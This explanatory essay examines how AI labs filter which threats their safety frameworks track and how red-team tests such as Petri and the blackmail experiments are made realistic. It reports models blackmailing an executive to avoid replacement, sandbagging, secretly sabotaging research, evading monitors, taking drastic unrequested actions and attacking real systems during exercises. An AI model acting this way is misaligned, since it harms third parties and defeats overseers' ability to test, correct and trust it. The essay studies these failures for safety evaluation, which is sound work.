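OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on an earlier version of Meta's:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
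- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with tools that existed before frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Meta has four criteria "for inclusion and omission" of threats. None is a separate criterion for measurability, but a threat counts as plausible only if it has at least one "simulatable" scenario, which has a similar effect to requiring measurability.

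A disaster can count as "plausible" here if someone can describe the steps that lead to it, even if its chance is one in a million. A fairly likely disaster fails if nobody can yet explain how it would happen. The rule therefore tests whether a scenario can be explained, not how probable it is. In practice the two are probably hard to separate, because few experts will spend weeks working out the steps of a scenario that sounds absurd, and it will then fail for lack of a pathway.

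The measurability criterion has even less to do with likelihood. One threat OpenAI is studying is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. The better a model is at this, the less a test will reveal, so sandbagging is hard to measure whether it is common or rare. When a forecasting tournament drops a question under a 5% rule, we at least know that someone thought the event unlikely, but a threat that a company leaves out because it has no good test for it could have any probability.

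Google DeepMind uses likelihood more directly. It chose risk domains where severe or significant risks "may be most likely to arise", and it sets its critical levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. It does not state how likely a path must be to count as a main one.

For one threat, though, DeepMind reverses the burden of proof. It starts regular risk assessments once a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Anthropic sets a similarly low bar for sabotage by its own models, which its framework covers once it is "plausible" that they could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

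Anthropic's policy does not give general criteria for including threats, but the company promises to state them in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Its threshold for automated research covers any field where sudden progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. Its current evaluations cover only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess, which leaves most of the listed threat untested.

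### What happens to a threat that fails

OpenAI keeps a waiting list of five "Research Categories". It develops threat models and tests for them but sets no capability level at which it must add safeguards or halt development. Some still affect its decisions. For example, if a model has a high capability in a tracked area and also shows that it can undermine safeguards, OpenAI requires the safety case for that model to take this into account.

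Nuclear weapons are on this list, even though OpenAI accepts that a nuclear attack would be severe. The company explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the threat outside a classified setting, and that a would-be bomb maker also needs fissile material and special equipment. The first reason is about measurement and the second is about likelihood, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed. Meta has also put nuclear weapons under study, mainly because access to materials is a greater obstacle than expert knowledge. DeepMind lists them alongside biological and chemical weapons.

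Meta's list of emerging threats also includes physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones to attack people. As a possible first test, Meta suggests having a model fly a simulated drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture in a house. If models failed, Meta might rule out the threat for the time being. Other harms that fail Meta's criteria, such as those that unfold gradually, go to safety processes outside the framework.

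The companies themselves decide whether to reconsider a threat:

| Company | Who reviews or approves changes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends changes, company leaders decide and a board committee provides oversight |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company |
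| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |
| Meta | The Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer confirm changes |

Meta and DeepMind promise a review at least once a year. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on DeepMind's latest version, considers it an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the team responsible for its framework, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

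Adding a threat to a safety framework can delay a product, because the company may then need new tests and safeguards before release. Unlike the organisers of a forecasting tournament, the people who choose the threats therefore have a commercial reason to leave out doubtful ones. Readers can't tell from the frameworks alone whether this has influenced any particular decision.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

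OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first "beta" version of its framework, released in December 2023, and removed it in April 2025. The company said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations. According to Fortune (2025), experts were split over the new version as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

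A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the original framework as its foundation. The new document covers harmful manipulation again, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It also sets a much lower bar for severity, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

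Manipulation is on the list, but OpenAI has no capability tiers for it, whereas it has three for each of the other three risks. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring models after release is usually better than testing them beforehand. A good argument for this is that an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and distribution, which a test of the model alone can't reproduce. But monitoring after release is a poor defence if the damage is hard to reverse, as it could be after a manipulated election.

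DeepMind had similar doubts but responded by setting a provisional threshold, whereas the other company responded by relying on monitoring. DeepMind describes research on severe manipulation risks as "nascent" and warns that it may change the threshold substantially. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

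### Fixed and open-ended risks in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes manipulation hard for a company to ignore. Developers of the most capable models can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks, even if it judges them implausible: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

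Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has written an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. It combines the four fixed categories with a step in which the developer lists other possible risks, analyses them and decides which are systemic. The developer's own judgement therefore still matters for any risk beyond the four.

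OpenAI describes a broad process that draws on internal research, academics, industry bodies and governments. The process produced the same four categories that the Code already required. The Code's drafters may have picked the four most important risks, or companies may have little reason to search hard for a fifth. We would need the longer list of candidates to know which explanation is right, and OpenAI has not published one.

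### Self-copying models and loss of control

Several companies have also downgraded autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint" that prompted more evaluation but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. It had concluded that capabilities at the original threshold were not dangerous enough to need them. In April 2025, OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category but put replication under study because the threat models were not mature enough.

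Fortune reports that some experts welcomed the stronger emphasis on autonomous replication in the new version of OpenAI's framework. Their reaction is understandable because the threat now had its own entry, but it was no longer among the tracked categories. The difference between the two companies' reasons matters for judging filters. Anthropic judged how dangerous a given capability was, and events could prove it wrong. OpenAI said only that it did not understand the threat well enough, so a later incident would not show that it had underestimated a probability.

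Loss of control moved in the other direction at Meta, which added it in April 2026. Meta defines it as a situation in which humans can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. This is difficult to fit into a framework that requires a causal pathway to a catastrophe, because nobody can list everything such a system might do. Meta's solution was to look at what many of the pathways have in common. It found that they often involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, and chose two to test:

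- evaluating a model's safety before deployment
- monitoring its behaviour during operation

Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if these safeguards failed, but doesn't specify that harm. A test of whether a model can evade its monitors is therefore relevant to many scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of or a curator would have rejected as absurd. Watertight generator rooms at Fukushima would have been a similarly general precaution.

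The approach has gaps. Two other failures, humans gradually losing the ability to oversee AI and models escaping from the company's systems, are still under study. Meta also uses a simple test to decide whether to run harder, more realistic ones. One checkpoint in the simple test is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a human professional at least two hours. A model that reaches none of the checkpoints is rated "moderate or lower" risk without the more realistic tests.

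A longer list of threats does not necessarily make a policy stricter. In the same update, Meta changed its response to a "critical" risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It also made the thresholds easier to reach. A model used to count as high or critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario; the main test is now whether it could "substantially contribute" to one.

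### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published an assessment of all twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

The table shows the median company's score in each area and the score of an imaginary company that matched the best competitor on each criterion.

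| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues scored most companies near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. They looked for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore what a model can do without starting from a listed threat, but found that companies mostly worked from predefined categories. This weakness differs from rejecting scenarios as absurd, because a company that never searches for unknown risks has few unfamiliar scenarios to reject.

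Companies have sometimes gone further and looked for threats they hadn't already identified. OpenAI's beta framework included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", and Meta describes workshops in which experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes. Workshops can find threats that experts can imagine, while open-ended tests can also reveal behaviour nobody expected. Meta acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario.

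The scores measure only what companies have written. A company could test widely and still score badly because it describes its work vaguely, or score well on detailed promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta have all revised their frameworks since, so the scores do not describe the 2026 versions.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard to judge whether they are right to leave out a threat. Outsiders could compare the risk from an unlisted threat with a stated limit, such as a 0.1% chance of a given catastrophe, but not with a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

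### Observed attacks and published concerns

Lists from outside the companies show how much the evidence required for entry affects which threats are included. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data. Its entries are based on attacks observed in the real world or realistically demonstrated by security researchers.

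This rule keeps out speculation and makes each entry useful to someone defending a real system, but it also excludes any catastrophe that has never happened and that nobody can safely demonstrate. A single demonstrated step, such as stealing a model, may still qualify even if the disaster that could follow does not.

The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2024, includes any risk that someone has already described. The first version collected 777 risks from 43 existing classifications and grouped them into 23 subdomains. The average source covered about eight of the subdomains (34%), and the most comprehensive covered about 70%.

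If sources covered subdomains at random, five average sources would together miss about an eighth of the subdomains. Real sources often draw on one another, so five would probably miss more. But the 34% figure does not measure how often people reject risks as implausible. A paper on discrimination may leave out biological weapons simply because they are not its subject. The repository also does not estimate how likely each risk is, so a company would still have to decide which of the hundreds to test.

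### The case for short lists

Testing for even one threat can take many people and a lot of time. Active Site's laboratory trial involved 153 novices and lasted eight weeks. Anthropic originally committed to a comprehensive assessment every three months, but changed the interval to six after finding that the shorter one pushed its teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin.

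OpenAI argues that a high bar for severity ensures that the worst risks get enough attention. Meta says its plausibility criterion keeps its framework practical and based on evidence. If a threat is vague, a company may also not know what result should worry it. For example, a developer that promised to test for "harm to society" could run almost any test and declare success.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can list a threat before it knows exactly how to measure it. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July 2026, and kept the threshold while admitting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A poorly defined threshold can lead to arguments about whether a model has crossed it, but removing this one would have left Anthropic with no public commitment to check.

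The strongest argument for short lists is that each rejected threat is too unlikely to justify its own test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company lists ten threats that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade, and rejects 500 that each have a 0.02% chance. Testing the rejected threats one by one would be a poor use of money, because each is 50 times less likely to cause a catastrophe than a listed one. But the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 for each group, so the company should look for measures that protect against many of the rejected threats at once, as Meta's tests of monitoring might.

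A short list of threats is more dangerous when people treat it as complete. DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels, reasoning that it should then lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to a severe risk. This holds only if the list covers every important route to severe harm, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that readers will underestimate whatever is missing. Meta more carefully considers a model below its thresholds safe to deploy without specific protection against "the threat scenarios and outcomes outlined here", which leaves open the possibility of others.

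Unlike some nuclear-waste programmes, none of the four companies publishes a full list of the threats it has considered and rejected. OpenAI and Meta name the threats they are studying, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish change logs that explain some removals. A threat proposed in a workshop leaves no public trace if it never reaches a published version of the framework. The companies also do not publish a probability for each threat they leave out, so even a complete list would not be enough to check their calibration.

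## Realism filters in red-team tests

Once a company lists a threat, testers must build situations in which a model could carry it out. The model may recognise such a situation as a test and behave differently than in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models simulated opportunities to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly, and in 36.3% when it reasoned in writing first.

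Testers usually worry that a model behaves better when it notices the test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn reported that suppressing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it.

Google DeepMind found that its Gemini model acted unethically less often when its reasoning described the situation as a trap or a safety test, but more often when it described the situation as a puzzle or fiction. These are correlations, so the description may not have caused the behaviour. Still, they mean that testers can't assume an artificial scenario understates the danger, or that it overstates it.

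### How Petri handles artificial scenarios

Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. It uses one AI model, the auditor, to test another. The auditor starts from a short written instruction, such as one to give the tested model private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. It then plays the user and makes up the contents of any files or programs the tested model tries to open. A third model scores the finished transcript for misbehaviour.

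The auditor can invent unrealistic details. Souly and colleagues saw it supply suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added a realism classifier, another model that checks each of the auditor's messages. If the classifier rates a message as too implausible, the auditor rewrites it before anything reaches the tested model.

The classifier rewrites scenarios instead of deleting them, so an unlikely event can disappear while the number of tests stays the same. The same can happen with FutureSearch's adjusted thresholds.

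Anthropic's researchers also revised the instructions by hand. They added specific names and places, cut language implying that nobody was watching, and made opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and placed them later. The revised instructions reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier reduced it by 37.2%, and the two together reduced it by 47.3%.

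Most models' rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the temptation because it now came late, surrounded by routine material, which likely explains the drop. If a model missed the temptation, the run is not evidence of how it would have behaved had it noticed.

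### Comparing tests with real use

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers also measure whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript, and it would be 50% if the judge could not tell them apart.

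Ordinary Petri tests of programming tasks had a realism win rate of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real instructions, tool descriptions and code. In these tests, the model had to fix a program that could not pass its checks, and the researchers watched for cheating. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic version as in the ordinary one.

Better materials helped much less in a scenario where a model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, because the situation itself was recognizable as a test. The win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar limit for ordinary chat, where harmful subjects and the odd structure of long conversations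 mattered more than the wording of each message.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried a method that used more compute. The auditor drafted several versions of each message, and a copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the one that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, refined messages | Concerning behaviour |
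|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The refined tests were less blunt and more gradual. In them, Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that came up as part of routine work, whereas it had refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary tests.

GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined tests left out the conditions under which it had misbehaved. In the ordinary tests, it sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. This happened when it had found documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and could not reach another human. The refined tests never combined these conditions, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would behave well under them. Curators distort a calibration curve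 in the same way when they delete the questions most likely to resolve yes.

Some tests also drifted from their purpose. When GPT-5.5 acted as the critic, only about 9% of its comments took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Drift can't fully explain GPT-5.5's lower score, though, because the score also fell in tests that kept to their purpose.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran longer tests with many attempts, using a similar amount of computing power. These brought out worse behaviour than the refined tests, but in less convincing scenarios. The researchers consider the longer tests better for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which rarely seem to behave differently for testers, but they prefer realistic tests for a model that might.

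### Two meanings of "unrealistic"

A reviewer who calls a scenario unrealistic may mean that the model will detect that it is a test, or that the situation will never happen. The first is a flaw in the test and a good reason to rewrite or drop the scenario. The second is a forecast, and dropping the scenario because of it is a plausibility filter. Testers then won't learn what the model would do if the forecast were wrong.

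Petri's classifier can mix up how likely an event is with how convincing the test looks, because Anthropic designed it to keep the auditor within what a real deployment "might believably produce". An unlikely event can itself make a model suspicious, but the two judgements often differ, since a skilled tester can stage a very unlikely event convincingly and a clumsy fake file can spoil a test about an everyday one.

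Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking file, from suspicion caused by the task. Anthropic uses the same distinction. It wants the classifier to remove clues in the environment but leave in unusual powers, secret information and conflicting goals where a test depends on them. It admits the boundary is often unclear and that the classifier sometimes removes too much or too little.

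Models can also mistake real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts that both came from real use, it tended to pick the one with harmful requests as the test. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A realism filter that relied on Sonnet 4.5's judgement could therefore remove situations that have already happened.

Removing a scenario isn't always justified, even if it would make the model suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that the model would probably also be suspicious if the same task came up in real use. The test would then still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

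Whether a situation will ever arise also depends on how widely people use a model. Suppose it arises in one of every ten million conversations, and a company handles 100 million conversations a day. A tester could read transcripts for a lifetime without seeing it, but the company should expect ten cases a day.

Anthropic's advice on writing new Petri scenarios partly guards against this. It recommends searching broadly for ideas that "don't need to be immediately plausible" and dropping those that are redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative. An improbable scenario can therefore become a candidate, though the classifier may still tone it down during the test.

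### The dispute over the blackmail experiments

The best-known argument about contrived scenarios concerns experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 on "agentic misalignment", in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to pursue its own ends without being asked to cause harm. The researchers gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the model's instructions also included a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

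The researchers closed off other solutions. For example, the emails implied that the chief executive was out of reach and that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
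| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |

When the emails contained neither a threat nor a conflict, no model tried blackmail.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the animals. They accept that the blackmail experiment shows that models can produce harmful behaviour. But they argue that because the scenario steered models towards blackmail, it reveals little about how inclined models are to blackmail people or how often they would do it in practice. They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage doesn't predict what he will do at home.

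Other critics were harsher. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi's round-up of the dispute, quotes the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist calling the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". It also quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the experimenters, who responded to a complaint about one line of the instructions by saying that the behaviour persisted without it. Google DeepMind later removed two sentences that it thought pushed models to scheme, but Gemini still resorted to blackmail in some runs. In one run, however, its reasoning described blackmail as the "solution" to a puzzle, which supports the comparison with an actor.

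Anthropic had conceded several of these points when it published the results. It said that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that placing the important facts side by side may have encouraged models to use them. It thought the exact scenarios were unlikely but "within the realm of possibility", and more likely to arise as companies give AI agents more work. The tests were meant to find failures before they caused real damage.

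Anthropic also had evidence that artificial scenarios might be hiding misbehaviour. In 500 further runs, it asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model tried blackmail in 55.1% of the 107 runs where it called the situation real, and in 6.5% of the 324 where it called it a test. The researchers didn't assign these answers at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. A model's stated reasoning also may not reflect what drives its actions.

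Summerfield and colleagues are right that the 96% blackmail rate is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail people, because Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly changed the scenario to make their own models misbehave more. But this is a weak reason to drop the scenario. Engineers learn something useful by loading a bridge until it cracks, even if no lorry that heavy will ever cross it. Here, an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate only to 37%, a failure worth knowing about however rare the situation is.

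Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they also found failures in new scenarios. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 runs. It interfered in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such rates, because they searched for failures in some models more than in others.

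In one real case of attempted coercion, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library. He had rejected the agent's code, and the attack was meant to make him reverse the decision. In 2025, a reviewer might have dismissed a scenario like this as far-fetched. A single case is enough to show that such an event can happen, though not to estimate how often.

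### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the exercises, in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret information. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

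Anthropic reports that the models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise, but a second configuration mistake prevented it.

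Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In that case, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Mythos 5 and the research model repeatedly described real systems as simulated, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test. In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by saying the models seemed to believe this, but in September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. When researchers replayed part of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

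Test planners don't seem to have considered such a case. Anthropic wrote that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Nothing it has published suggests that anyone proposed such an exercise and had it rejected. On this evidence, the incidents were unknown unknowns (or unknown knowns, if someone outside the planning team had foreseen them) rather than dismissed events in Aven's sense, and a plausibility filter did not cause the omission.

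Even if someone had proposed such a test, a realism filter could have weakened it. Petri 2.0 treats inconsistent responses from the simulated environment as a flaw to remove, and a test in which a model is told it is offline while real websites respond to its requests is inconsistent by design. A reviewer might also have objected that no competent tester would leave the connection open. She would almost certainly have been right about any single run, since the first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic had reviewed.

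Anthropic has since added exercises of this kind. In one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions for it arise in real use.

These figures are also hard to interpret because the model's reasoning in every run with severe harm correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, but the same conclusion was wrong during the real incidents. Making the exercise more convincing would not fully solve this, because a model that accepted everything as real would no longer face the confusion that preceded the attacks. To study that confusion safely, testers need a simulation with some signs of being fake, and a realism filter would tend to remove those signs.

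## Ways to measure what was rejected

The most direct way to check a plausibility filter is to keep a few of the questions it would remove. Organisers pick these at random, ask forecasters to answer them along with the questions that passed, and count each one several times to represent the rejected questions that were not asked.

The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. If a question had a probability π of being asked, its outcome y counts 1/π times:

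Estimated number of events in the pool = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Questions that pass the filter are certain to be asked, so each counts once. In the earlier example, curators keep 100 of 1,000 questions. Suppose 18 of the 900 rejected events, or 2%, will happen. If organisers ask a random 90 of the rejected questions, each counts ten times. The sample will contain an average of 1.8 events that happen, so the estimate will average 18, the correct number. The same weights correct a calibration curve because they cancel the factor by which the curators' choices shift each point.

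The estimate is right on average but very imprecise, with a standard error of about 13. The sample has a 15% chance of containing no events, which gives an estimate of zero, and a single event gives an estimate of ten. The forecaster in that example gave each rejected scenario a 0.5% chance. Three events among the 90 would be strong evidence that her forecasts were too low, but the sample would contain that many only about a quarter of the time. Sampling 300 of the rejected scenarios instead would cut the standard error to about 6.

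Organisers could gain precision with less work by asking for forecasts on only 90 rejected questions and checking the outcomes of all 900. Forecasts have to be collected in advance, but anyone can look up outcomes later, even for questions nobody forecast. If the 90 forecasts averaged 0.5%, the forecaster would have expected about 4.5 events among the 900, and 18 would be far too many to attribute to chance. At the 13 minutes per question that FutureSearch needed, checking 900 outcomes would take 195 hours, though checking for obvious disasters would be much quicker.

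Sampling fails if some rejected questions have no chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for their absence. This could easily happen if a curator looks at the random draw and quietly replaces the silliest questions. Organisers should also avoid telling forecasters which questions had been rejected, because that suggests a low probability.

### A written reason for every rejection

Curators can also record why they rejected each question and how likely they thought the event was. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant has kept a record of this kind since the 1990s. The plant stores waste from the US nuclear weapons programme, contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, more than 600 metres below the New Mexico desert.

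The US Environmental Protection Agency requires the Department of Energy, which runs the repository, to show that releases will stay within set limits for 10,000 years after it closes. The department must identify every process and event that could affect the site, and explain why it leaves any of them out of its calculations. The Department of Energy's *Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2014) lists 245 entries, with three permitted reasons for exclusion:

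| Reason | Example of an exclusion |
|---|---|
| Low probability | A nuclear explosion, because nothing in the repository could compress plutonium fast enough |
| Low consequence | Containers moving through the salt, since even 28 metres would make little difference |
| Regulation | The effects of oil and gas extraction techniques used after someone drills a future borehole |

The department started its candidate pool with a Swedish list that drew on nine earlier studies. It restored entries that the Swedish compilers had dropped as irrelevant to their repository, and added others after staff and outside groups reviewed a draft. It reviews the list every five years. In 2014, it updated 61 entries and changed one decision.

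The low-probability rule lets the department ignore an event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, an average of one in 100 million per year. But the department could not estimate a meaningful probability for most of the events it excluded under this rule, so it relied on qualitative arguments. It assumes a probability of zero for natural events that have left no trace in the surrounding Delaware Basin.

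That assumption resembles the one behind the Fukushima sea defences, but the evidence for it is much better. The salt is 250 million years old, according to *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository* (Tracy, Dustin and Ewing, 2016). If an event would have left traces and has not happened in that time, its chance over the next 10,000 years is at most about 1.2 in 10,000, by the same 95% rule that applies to a run of tail questions without an event. This bound is close to the threshold, but it assumes a constant risk.

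Human activity has no such record. The Environmental Protection Agency used a 100-year average to forecast 67 boreholes per square kilometre near the site over 10,000 years. Tracy and colleagues point out that the rate between 2002 and 2012 would give 148. Neither figure reliably predicts drilling in the distant future, but because the agency published its figure, outsiders could check it and argue that it was too low.

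### The drum that burst in 2014

On February 14, 2014, a drum in the repository burst and released plutonium and americium, some of which reached the surface. Twenty-one workers were exposed to low levels of radiation, and the highest dose was similar to that of a chest X-ray. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with nitrate salts and, to absorb liquid, a wheat-based cat litter. The salts and litter reacted, and the heat forced the lid open.

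The list of 245 entries included heat-producing chemical reactions, which the department had excluded because it judged their consequences to be low. It had calculated that reactions involving materials such as cement, aluminium and magnesium oxide would warm the repository by less than 12°C, but it had not calculated the effect of a reaction between nitrate salts and cat litter.

This does not prove that the exclusion was wrong. The list covers only the period after the repository closes, and the long-term calculations already assume that every container fails immediately. But before applying the three reasons for exclusion, the department had deleted construction and operating errors from the original list because it had procedures to ensure that staff would build and run the repository properly. These errors therefore have no entries of their own.

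A separate safety analysis covered accidents while the repository was in use. *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), a Department of Energy investigation report written before anyone knew the cause of the release, describes how analysts narrowed more than 650 hazard scenarios to about 150, and then to seven accidents for detailed calculation. None of the seven applied to the underground area when it was unoccupied, as it was on the night of the release. Recent revisions had removed 15 of the 22 accidents previously selected, without giving a justification.

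One scenario the analysts wrongly left out was a roof fall in a section still in use. The investigators considered this a possible cause of the release, but the cause turned out to be chemical, so including the roof fall in the analysis would not have identified the fault in the drum.

The shorter list of 150 scenarios did include rapid burning inside a waste container, and the investigators thought the analysis had probably allowed for a larger release than the one that occurred. The analysts had considered this general kind of accident but missed how it would come about. Someone at Los Alamos had raised the incompatibility of the two materials during packing, but investigators later found no evidence that anyone had done a technical evaluation of the cat litter. The accident was therefore closer to a failure to use existing knowledge than to a scenario being considered and dismissed.

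When a monitor detected radiation, the ventilation system switched to filters, which caught an estimated 99.5% of the airborne material. The safety analysis had not included the filters as a protection. The Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Documented Safety Analysis* (2016) includes a section on heat-producing reactions, among accidents beyond those used to set the main safety controls.

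Forecasting organisers could improve on this model by requiring a rough probability for every rejection. If the curators' probabilities for 900 rejects add up to 4.5 and 18 of the events happen, they are rejecting questions too readily. The record would also show how many events were dismissed in total, a figure that inquiries into disasters lack. Separate codes for "implausible", "redundant" and "badly worded" would show whether plausibility was the problem. Curators who merge scenarios should keep the originals, because details can disappear when 650 scenarios become seven.

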